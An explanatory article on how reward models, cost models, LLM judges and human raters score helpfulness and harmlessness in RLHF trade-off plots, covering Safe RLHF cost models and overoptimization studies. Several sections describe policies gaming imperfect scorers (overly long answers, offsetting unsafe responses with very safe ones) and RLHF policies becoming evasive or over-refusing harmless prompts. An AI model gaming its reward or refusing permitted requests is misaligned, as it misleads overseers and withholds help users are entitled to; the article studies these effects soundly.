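# Reward-model scores and human judgments as measures in safety trade-off plots

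## What do the axes of a safety trade-off plot show, and who scores them?

Chatbot developers usually want a language model to be helpful, which means doing what the user asks and doing it well. They also want it to be harmless, which means not abusing people or assisting with dangerous or criminal plans. These aims conflict on some requests. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, and one that obeyed every request would help people commit crimes. Researchers who compare ways of training such models therefore often draw a scatter plot with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. Each point is one version of the model, called a policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a system that chooses actions (for a chatbot, the next word).

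Each point on the plot needs two scores, which come from people or other models. In many published plots, the scores come from the same models used to train the policy. This might matter because of how that training works.

### How a policy learns from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes it for an early assistant built at Anthropic. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task chose the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

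The researchers then fitted a second model to these choices. This reward model, which they call a preference model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would choose. In the last stage, the policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. Bai and colleagues also subtracted from the score a small penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. No person takes part in this last stage, so the policy can learn what people want only through the reward model's scores.

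The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. It would predict 95% for a gap of 3 and 50% for equal scores. Fitting penalises bad predictions. For each recorded comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the person chose. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

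The formula uses only the difference between two reward scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning of its own. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also note that each response in a typical preference dataset is compared with only one other response, once. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from the text itself. A policy constantly writes new responses during training, so nearly every score used to train it is a prediction for a response that nobody has compared with another.

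A single reward model tends to measure both helpfulness and harmlessness poorly. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give an example of a request involving someone's email, where their harmlessness model scored the refusal higher and their helpfulness model scored the informative answer higher. Many researchers now train a separate model for each aim. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on helpfulness choices and a cost model on harm. A higher cost score means a more harmful response, and zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe.

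### From a policy to a point, and from points to a frontier

To place a policy on the plot, an evaluator collects its responses to a fixed set of test prompts, scores each response on both axes and averages the scores on each axis. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) formally write each coordinate as the policy's expected reward on that objective, over prompts and the policy's responses. When a cost model scores harm, authors usually flip the sign of its scores so that higher is better on both axes.

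One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and strictly better on at least one. The frontier (often called the Pareto front) is the set of policies that no other policy in the comparison dominates. Researchers usually trace it by training the same model several times with different weights on the two aims. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight on helpfulness to 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 and joins the five resulting points into a curve for each method. The method with the outermost curve counts as the best. Other plots follow a single training run over time. In the best-known figure from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), points further to the right are later training steps.

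Authors mainly want such a plot to show that a new method moves the frontier outward, but methods often only move along the existing one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in experiments with AI agents, all the training configurations fell near one downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), and training for safety and helpfulness together only produced another point on that line. The frontier also depends on which policies are compared and how they are scored. Adding one strong policy can remove several others from the frontier, and a policy that dominates under one scorer may not dominate under another.

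### Four units that do not convert cleanly

The simplest unit is the mean score. Its zero and scale depend on the reward model that produced it, so a helpfulness of 5 in one paper cannot be compared with a 7 in another without some reference point. *Safety Game* (2025), a study of safer answer selection, interprets its scores relative to the mean score that the same reward model gives to a set of reference answers.

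A harmless ratio is the share of responses that a given evaluator classes as safe. It is easier to interpret than the mean harmlessness score, and the two can move in opposite directions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report both for the same policies in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Their starting model had a mean harmlessness score of 1.78 and a harmless ratio of 69.24%. After training with the Safe RLHF method, the mean rose to 1.83 and the ratio fell to 68.35%. These differences are tiny, but in general a policy can raise its mean by making safe answers safer while a few more answers are classed as unsafe.

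A win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the policy's response to that of a fixed opponent, often the model before preference training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports win rates alongside mean reward and cost for four policies. The policies rank in the same order on both kinds of measure, but the gaps between them differ. Between the two least safe policies, the mean cost falls by 1.67 and the harmlessness win rate rises by 6.5 percentage points. Between the two safest, the cost falls by only 0.06 but the win rate still rises by 5.6 points, so they would nearly coincide on a cost axis despite being well separated on a win-rate axis. The shape of a trade-off curve depends on both the unit and the evaluator, and some of the mismatch here may come from who judged the wins.

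Elo scores, borrowed from chess, summarise many pairwise contests in one number per policy. The data can be plentiful. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Elo uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, but scores whole models rather than single responses. If policy A's Elo score is D points above policy B's, A's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 174 points therefore gives an expected win rate of about 73%, as does a gap of 1 between reward scores. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) gives the exact conversion: the Elo gap is the reward gap multiplied by 400 and divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

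Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, and every study chooses its own reference point. That study set zero at the stock reply "I can't help you with that." Dai and colleagues gave their starting model 1,000. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which people made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, set zero at an existing Anthropic model, Claude Instant 1.2. One of the new models scored 22 for harmlessness and the other 0, a gap that was barely statistically significant. A 22-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, though a tightly cropped axis might make it look larger.

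Converting reward to Elo also assumes that the reward model correctly predicts people's choices. Bai and colleagues' 2022 RLHF study found that it did so quite well on responses like those in its training data. But as policies trained against the reward model, its predictions stopped matching the Elo scores from crowdworkers. This is a symptom of overoptimization, which means training against an imperfect score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure stops improving.

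### Who supplies the numbers

The same scoring model can be used to train a policy or to evaluate it. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, which is to judge the quality of generated text. Developers use reward models to change a model and evaluation metrics to monitor it. Gehrmann also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. So for any axis, it matters how the scorer relates to the policy's training.

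Some papers plot scores from the training scorer itself, meaning the reward model, cost model or judge whose output the policy was optimised to improve. Li and colleagues, for example, evaluated their policies with the same reward and cost models they had used in fine-tuning. This takes little extra work and shows whether the optimisation worked, but not whether people would find the responses better.

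Some scorers take no part in training the policy but learned from the same data. Chen and colleagues trained their policies directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. For the axes, they used public reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which also supplied the preference pairs. Such a scorer is strictly a held-out evaluator, because its output played no part in training or selecting the policy. But if the crowdworkers behind the dataset were biased toward long or confident answers, the policy and the scorer may both have learned that bias. This overlap is hard to avoid when most of the field relies on a few datasets. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 501 public reward models trained on the dataset that Anthropic released from its RLHF work.

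A separate automatic judge breaks or at least weakens that link. The judge is usually an LLM judge, a large general-purpose language model that receives two responses and a set of instructions and picks the better response. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a rubric that puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A different rubric could produce a different winner.

The remaining source is human raters, whose judgments the other sources are meant to imitate. These judgments also depend on instructions. In the *Constitutional AI* study, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. They say this is why two of their older models, only one of which was trained for harmlessness, ended up closer together on the harmlessness axis than expected.

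Dai and colleagues used three of these sources to score the same four policies, a starting model and the results of three rounds of training. The sources were reward and cost models fitted to the data of all three rounds, GPT-4, and people. All three show large improvement overall, but the sizes differ. From the starting model to the last round, helpfulness rose by 245 Elo points according to GPT-4 and 364 according to people, or expected win rates of about 80% and 89%. Harmlessness rose by 268 points according to GPT-4 and 238 according to people. The researchers call the GPT-4 and human evaluations almost consistent, which seems fair for their conclusion that the method improves both qualities. But harmlessness improved more than helpfulness according to GPT-4, and less according to people.

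### An invented example

The figures below are made up for illustration. Three policies, A, B and C, come from successive stages of one training run. The reward models used in training give each policy's responses a mean score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. People read the same responses and mark each one as helpful or not and as harmless or not.

| Policy (invented) | Helpfulness, training model | Harmlessness, training model | Share helpful, people | Share harmless, people |
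|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

On the plot scored by the training reward models, C beats B and B beats A on both axes, so C is the only point on the frontier and there is no trade-off. On the plot scored by humans, each step from A to B to C raises harmlessness and lowers helpfulness, so all three policies are on the frontier and a developer has to choose among them. Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 10 percentage points and raises harmlessness by 25, while moving from B to C lowers helpfulness by 20 and raises harmlessness by 1. Only a developer who values a point of harmlessness more than 20 times as much as a point of helpfulness should move from B to C, but on the first plot C looks like the best choice for every developer.

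The training models ranked the policies correctly on harm, and the reversal comes entirely from the helpfulness axis. One half of the table also reports a mean and the other a share, which can rank policies differently even when the same scorer produces both. A careful evaluator would convert both sets of verdicts to the same unit before attributing the reversal to the scorer.

If a scorer overrates every policy's helpfulness by two points, comparisons between the policies don't change. Errors that differ between policies can change them, and training against a scorer tends to produce such errors because it rewards whatever the scorer overrates. Readers of such a plot therefore need to know when the choice of scorer would change the conclusion. The answer may differ between a modest conclusion, such as that C is safer than A, and the claim that C has escaped the trade-off altogether.

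## What does a cost model trained for safety measure?

Many papers take their harm axis from the cost model that the Safe RLHF project published with its data and code. Other researchers now use this model to train policies, evaluate them, or both. The model predicts how roughly 70 crowdworkers, following one set of written guidelines, would have judged a response, rather than measuring harm directly.

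### Two labels and an imagined response

Dai and colleagues asked the crowdworkers for two kinds of judgment about harm. The workers first labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe. The guidelines list 14 categories of harm, ranging from grave ones, such as terrorism and child abuse, to much broader ones, such as lying, adult content and controversial politics. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The workers then ranked two answers to the same question for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness.

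The safety label records whether an answer is safe but not how harmful it is, so an insult and a set of bomb instructions get the same label. The ranking shows which of two answers is more harmful, without showing whether either is safe. In about 62% of the roughly 95,000 pairs collected over three rounds, both answers were safe, and the workers still had to rank one as more harmful.

The cost model learns from both. Let A be the answer that people ranked as more harmful and B the other one, with costs C(A) and C(B). Let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is

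loss = −ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A × C(A)) − ln σ(s_B × C(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term is the usual ranking loss and shrinks as A's cost rises above B's. The other two terms shrink as unsafe answers move above zero and safe answers move below it. Suppose A is unsafe and has a cost of 2, while B is safe and has a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If the model had given B a cost of +1, the order would still be right, but the total would be 1.75 because B would be on the wrong side of zero.

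Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are also comparisons. Each one compares a response with an imaginary response to the same question that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person would find a response with cost C more harmful than the borderline one is σ(C), which is 88% for a cost of 2 and 12% for a cost of −2. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the safety label already records which side of it each response falls on.

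A single cost therefore has a meaning that a single reward score lacks. But the borderline response is specific to one question, and the workers only ranked answers to the same question. The data don't directly show that a cost of 6 on a question about shoplifting is worse than a cost of 3 on a question about explosives, yet averaging costs over a set of test prompts treats it as twice as bad.

The safety labels greatly affect the result. When the researchers trained a model on the first round's harm rankings alone, it ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no cut-off would separate them. The cost model trained with the labels ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched 95.62% of the safety labels.

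The reward model is a separate network trained on the helpfulness rankings of the same pairs, using only the ranking loss. Its training data favor compliance even when the request is harmful. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. An answer that begins to explain should rank higher than a refusal on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. On a plot scored by these two models, competent help with a crime therefore counts as helpful and is penalized only on the cost axis.

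### What the test accuracies cover

For their evaluations, the researchers trained a "unified" version of each model on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds. On test data from the same mix, the unified cost model ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly and classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The unified reward model ranked 73.95% of pairs correctly. So the cost model is better at telling whether an answer is safe than which of two answers is more harmful. Ranking is hard for people too, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another on only about two thirds of the harm judgments.

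The figures seem typical of the data. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller cost model on the project's public dataset and got 66.57% for ranking and 85.99% for classification.

Accuracy depends on both the cost model and the test set. The first round's cost model classified 95.62% of its test answers correctly. The second round's classified 84.54% correctly, on data that included answers from a newly trained policy and prompts that the researchers had written to break that policy. Both the model and the data changed between rounds, so either could have contributed to the drop, but it shows that accuracy on one test set doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on the next batch of responses.

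Training a policy against the cost model also rewards the cost model's mistakes. Suppose a policy writes 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses, and the cost model classifies 86% of each group correctly. It passes 430 safe responses and 70 unsafe ones. If training then teaches the policy to write only the kinds of response that passed, in the same proportions, the harmless ratio would be 100% according to the cost model's scores and 86% according to human judgments. The cost model's accuracy on its original test set would still be 86%. The real outcome could be better or worse, depending on whether training finds new mistakes that the test set never contained.

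As a precaution, Dai and colleagues collected new answers from the latest policy in each round and retrained both models on them. They also compared checkpoints from the same training run and tried to stop before the policy had over-optimised. They chose the checkpoint using the unified models and human judgments on a small test set. The unified models also produced the scores in the reward-and-cost plots, so those scores did not come from held-out evaluators.

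### Why the mean cost and the harmless ratio can part

Safe RLHF tries to maximise reward while keeping cost low. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the mean cost instead. A policy can satisfy this constraint and still give unsafe responses, which Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. In their two-prompt example, a policy's responses have costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though the second response is unsafe.

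Low costs on some responses can easily offset high costs on others because the cost can keep falling after the probability of a harmful judgment has almost reached zero. At a cost of −5, the model already gives a probability of under 1% that a person would find the response more harmful than the borderline. Moving from −5 to −10 changes that probability by less than one percentage point, but it lowers the mean as much as moving another response from +2.5 to −2.5, which changes its class from harmful to harmless. A stricter limit is a partial remedy. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues required a mean cost of −3 or lower instead of zero.

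Peng and colleagues tested this on prompts for which the starting policy already had a mean cost below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe by the cost model's cut-off. By the end of training with the Safe RLHF method, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe. Their alternative, rectified policy optimization, penalises only the positive part of each cost, so a very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example, the penalty would be the average of 0 and 5. The algorithm splits each training batch at zero cost. It optimises the safe responses for helpfulness alone and trades reward against cost for the unsafe ones. With this method, only a few responses per batch remained unsafe.

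For its main evaluation, the paper takes both axes from the published reward and cost models also used in training. It acknowledges that these models may be biased and adds a check by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which graded each response for safety out of 10. A grade above 5 counted as safe. The table covers two starting models and three training methods: Safe RLHF, rectified policy optimization, and SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, first for one aim and then for the other.

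| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
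| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama policy trained with SACPO has a mean cost of 4.12, well on the unsafe side, but the same cost model rates most of its responses as safe.

Rectified policy optimization ranked first for safety on both starting models, whether responses were scored by the cost model or by GPT-4o, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from overfitting to the cost model. This is decent evidence that their policies are the safest of those compared, but weaker evidence about how safe they are, since GPT-4o rated far fewer responses safe in every row. On Alpaca-7B, second place depends on the scorer. Safe RLHF beats SACPO by about 10 percentage points under the cost model and loses by about 8 under GPT-4o.

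That reversal could be due to the change of scorer or the change of prompts, and the table can't separate the two. The scorer could matter because the Safe RLHF policy had trained against a cost model and SACPO had not. But the two scorers also mostly judged responses to different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the Safe RLHF test set, while GPT-4o graded responses to 100 prompts from that set and 418 from four other datasets covering physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. Peng and colleagues sensibly did not run the cost model on those four datasets, because they doubted that it would be accurate on such unfamiliar data.

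### Safe responses scored as unsafe

A policy that has learned to exploit the cost model would look safer than it is. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost model also scores many harmless responses as unsafe. They give two reasons.

Their first criticism is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words and ignores meaning. For example, it gave 0.586 to an answer about killing time at the airport that recommends reading, music and people-watching, while their own model gave it 0.018. The Safe RLHF model gave 0.985 to a polite refusal to suggest a good place for a murder, and their model gave it 0.076.

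The second reason is that the ranking loss forces an order on pairs in which both responses are harmless. Pandit and colleagues argue that this can push a safe response's cost into the unsafe range. In their toy calculation, one very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and people always rank a second response, also labelled safe, as slightly more harmful. The ranking term pushes the second response's cost up and the label term pulls it down. K responses have K labels and K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so they weight the label term by K and the ranking term by K(K − 1)/2. At K = 5 there are twice as many pairs as labels, and the combined loss is lowest when the second response's cost is about 0.1, which is unsafe.

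The calculation doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes a label term for each response in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. If the second response gets one label term per comparison, its best cost is −0.45 for any K. Both responses are then still classified as safe and ranked in the right order. The ranking term still pulls the second response's cost closer to zero than its label alone would, and ordinary prediction error might then push it above zero. But the toy example doesn't show that the loss itself misclassifies safe responses.

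Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain classifier. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta chat model, on 2,500 prompts and responses labeled only as safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. By design, the set includes harmless responses that contain alarming words. Any information that could help a criminal is labeled unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1.

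To compare the two scorers, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF policy and had people check the ones that each scorer passed as safe. The new classifier passed 786, of which people confirmed 714 (90.8%). The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94, of which people confirmed 86 (91.5%). The main difference is in how many safe responses each scorer rejected, and the cost model rejected at least 628 that people considered safe. The paper's headline figure of about 92% agreement with human judgment appears to be the share of passed responses that people confirmed, on which the cost model does just as well.

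This is a serious charge, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with other people's results from the cost model. Pandit and colleagues also ran it on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses but accepted only 44 of the 466 safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.8%. Calling everything unsafe would have scored 53.4%. Dai and colleagues reported 85.83% for their unified model, and the published cost model that Peng and colleagues used accepted 90.58% of a Safe RLHF policy's responses on that project's test prompts. Pandit and colleagues don't explain the gap. All the Safe RLHF scores in their printed examples lie between 0 and 1, whereas the original costs run from about −20 to 20. They may have rescaled the costs, and a cut-off in the wrong place would then produce this pattern. This is a guess, and differences in the model version or input format could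 also be responsible.

The same doubt applies to the claim that the cost model reacts to keywords. XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the Safe RLHF cost model got only 18 of them right. A model that rejects nearly everything would fail this test whether or not it reacted to particular words. A better experiment would score pairs of harmless responses that differ only in the alarming word.

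This problem affects comparisons of the finished policies less, because people judged the responses directly. Pandit and colleagues had people compare their policy's responses with those of a Safe RLHF policy on 1,172 prompts from their own test set, which includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). For harmlessness, their policy won 677 comparisons, lost 455 and tied 40, a win rate of 59%. For helpfulness, it won 602, lost 503 and tied 67, a win rate of 54%. They do not report how many people judged the responses.

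Their policy differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its training objective, so the win rates alone don't isolate the effect of the cost model. In a further experiment that separates the two better, they trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective and had people judge the responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks. With the original cost model and objective, 57.0% of responses were safe. Changing only the cost model raised this to 71.0%, changing only the objective raised it to 67.5%, and changing both raised it to 91.5%. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, rated 53.0%, 68.0%, 63.5% and 93.5% of responses safe, in the same order. Training with the new cost model does seem to make policies safer on jailbreaks, although part of the cost model's training data imitated the style of this benchmark.

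Dai and colleagues had found the reverse. Harmlessness improved much less when they used a safety classifier's output in place of their cost model. The two studies used different classifiers, data and training objectives, so neither result settles whether a cost model should use comparisons.

### What a correlation would leave open

Other researchers have treated the published cost model as reliable enough to use on its own. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce safe behaviour and used mean cost as their main measure of safety. They chose it for its efficiency, widespread use and alignment with human judgments, citing three earlier papers. They trained their policies directly on a different preference dataset, so the cost model was a held-out evaluator. They also applied it to four sets of adversarial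 prompts, including some from outside the Safe RLHF project, a kind of use that Peng and colleagues avoided.

Researchers often support such a choice with a correlation. Suppose cost scores had a correlation of −0.77 with safety grades from GPT-4. The correlation would be negative because a high cost means harm and a high grade means safety. It would also be strong, and hard to explain if the cost model responded to little besides alarming words. Its square is 0.59, so a straight line fitted to one set of scores would account for about 59% of the variation in the other.

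Such a correlation would not show where the line between safe and unsafe falls. Adding 5 to every cost leaves any correlation unchanged, but it moves every response with a cost between −5 and 0 to the unsafe side. A cost model could therefore order responses well and still reject most of the safe ones, as in the results that Pandit and colleagues reported. On a trade-off plot, such a constant error would not affect comparisons of mean cost, but it could badly distort the harmless ratios, which depend on the cut-off.

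The correlation also depends on the mix of responses. In the safety-neurons study, Chen and colleagues report that Llama 2's mean cost on one prompt set fell from 2.2 before safety training to −11.8 after it. Almost any sensible scorer would show a drop when the difference is that large, so pooling responses from before and after training can produce a high correlation even if the scorers rank two safety-trained policies differently. Points near a frontier are usually much closer together. GPT-4 also makes errors, some of which the cost model may share. A correlation measured on policies that weren't trained against the cost model doesn't show that the relationship would hold for a policy that was.

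## Why can a score keep rising when the behaviour stops improving?

Training changes the responses being scored. A reward model is right fairly often about new responses like those it learned from. It scores some too high and others too low, but most of these errors cancel over a large sample, so the mean score is roughly accurate.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they scored well because they were good or because the reward model overrated them, and the errors stop cancelling. If score and quality share a unit, then

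mean score = mean quality + mean error

and training can raise the left side by raising either term on the right. Early in training, quality usually rises. Later, the mean error may grow while quality stands still or falls, and the mean score still goes up. An improvement that comes only from the error is an illusory gain: it appears under the training scorer but not under a better reference.

Suppose the longer answer was also the better one in nearly all the training comparisons. The reward model may then learn that longer is always better. This does little harm until the policy writes answers longer than those in the data, after which extra length raises the score without improving quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, having seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

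### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Finding the point where quality stops rising is expensive because it takes many human labels at many stages of training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They treated the score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of these proxies and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score as optimisation progressed.

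The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to each prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but as n increases, the selected responses differ more from what the policy would normally generate. The KL divergence of their distribution from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for n = 1 and grows slowly after that.

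With either method, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and fit these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting policy has a gold score of 0. A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes overoptimization start sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 responses per prompt.

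| Responses per prompt | d | Gold score | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6% |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 | 14% |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | nearly 100% |

The last column suggests why the gold score falls. Suppose the starting policy writes a kind of response that the proxy badly overrates once in 1,000 tries. Such a response almost never appears in six tries but nearly always appears in 22,000, and it is selected if the proxy scores it above everything else. In this example, writing 150 times as many responses as the peak requires lowers quality to the level reached with six.

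The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold close to the starting policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Two policies produced by different methods may therefore have the same KL divergence but have gone through very different amounts of optimisation.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. However, they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. When a plot uses the training scorer's scores, readers usually have only those proxy scores, and they can't use these curves to work back to the gold scores.

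Larger proxies helped mainly by slowing the decline. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement in gold score over one pass, but one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

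The experiment's obvious weakness is that it used the gold model in place of human judges. The gold model and the proxies were the same kind of language model, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also can't detect mistakes in the labels themselves, such as workers choosing an answer that only looks right. Both problems could make the real gap larger than the measured one. The rise and fall does seem to hold outside OpenAI's models, since Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with public models and data in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

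### Choosing the best of several noisy scores

A developer can inflate a reported score without further training by choosing the checkpoint that scored best. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each one's mean score has a standard error of 0.1 because the test set is small. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.15 above the true value. Choosing that checkpoint does no harm, because the others are no better.

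Gao and colleagues give a formula for the general case. Let the proxy score be the gold score plus independent noise with a mean of zero, both normally distributed. Among responses or checkpoints with a given proxy score, the expected gold score is

mean + (proxy score − mean) × (gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance))

If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, only half the winner's lead over the average is real.

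Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the inflation that came from the choice of prompts. It doesn't remove the scorer's consistent errors about that checkpoint's style, and choosing by score also favours checkpoints with such errors. Dai and colleagues, for instance, chose their Safe RLHF checkpoints partly with the same unified models that later scored the plots. Fresh prompts alone would not have shown whether those models overrated the chosen checkpoints.

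The formula also implies that noise of this kind cannot make quality fall, because the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to the policy leaving the range of responses that the proxy was trained to score. Repeated selection alone would lead a developer to overstate real progress, but training past the peak can make the policy worse while its score improves.

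### Two scorers, two peaks

Each axis of a trade-off plot has its own scorer, and the two scorers need not fail at the same time. Suppose a policy's helpfulness follows the curve from the table above, with its peak at d = 2, and its harmlessness follows a similar curve with β = 0.125 and a peak at d = 4. Between d = 2 and d = 3, true harmlessness rises from 1.50 to 1.88 and true helpfulness falls from 1.00 to 0.75. If both proxy scores are still rising, the policy appears to improve on both axes, although it actually traded helpfulness for harmlessness. The same thing happened between B and C in the first section's invented example.

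The errors may also vary along a frontier of policies trained with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The more weight an aim gets in training, the harder the policy is optimised against that aim's scorer. The plot may therefore overstate helpfulness most at the helpful end and harmlessness most at the harmless end. This would stretch the curve and could make its extremes look better than they are.

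In Bai and colleagues' 2022 RLHF study, crowdworkers chose the more harmful response in each harmlessness comparison, so the data contained plenty of information about what to avoid and very little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. During training, the policies' harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. A refusal contains none of the faults that the preference model had learned to penalize, and the policies became evasive. An evasive policy can get a very high harmlessness score, even though people might prefer an equally harmless answer that explains the objection or offers some safe help.

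In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards together. One reward measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an evaluation score that averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety. They looked for the values of the two rewards at which this score peaked. When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

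They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the peaks found for each reward separately. To test whether the difference mattered, they trained policies to hold each reward at a target while staying as close as possible to the starting policy. Targets from the joint surface gave better results than targets from the separate peaks, and targets 10% higher or lower than the joint ones did worse. A developer who finds good stopping scores for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate runs therefore can't safely assume that those scores are right for a run that trains on both.

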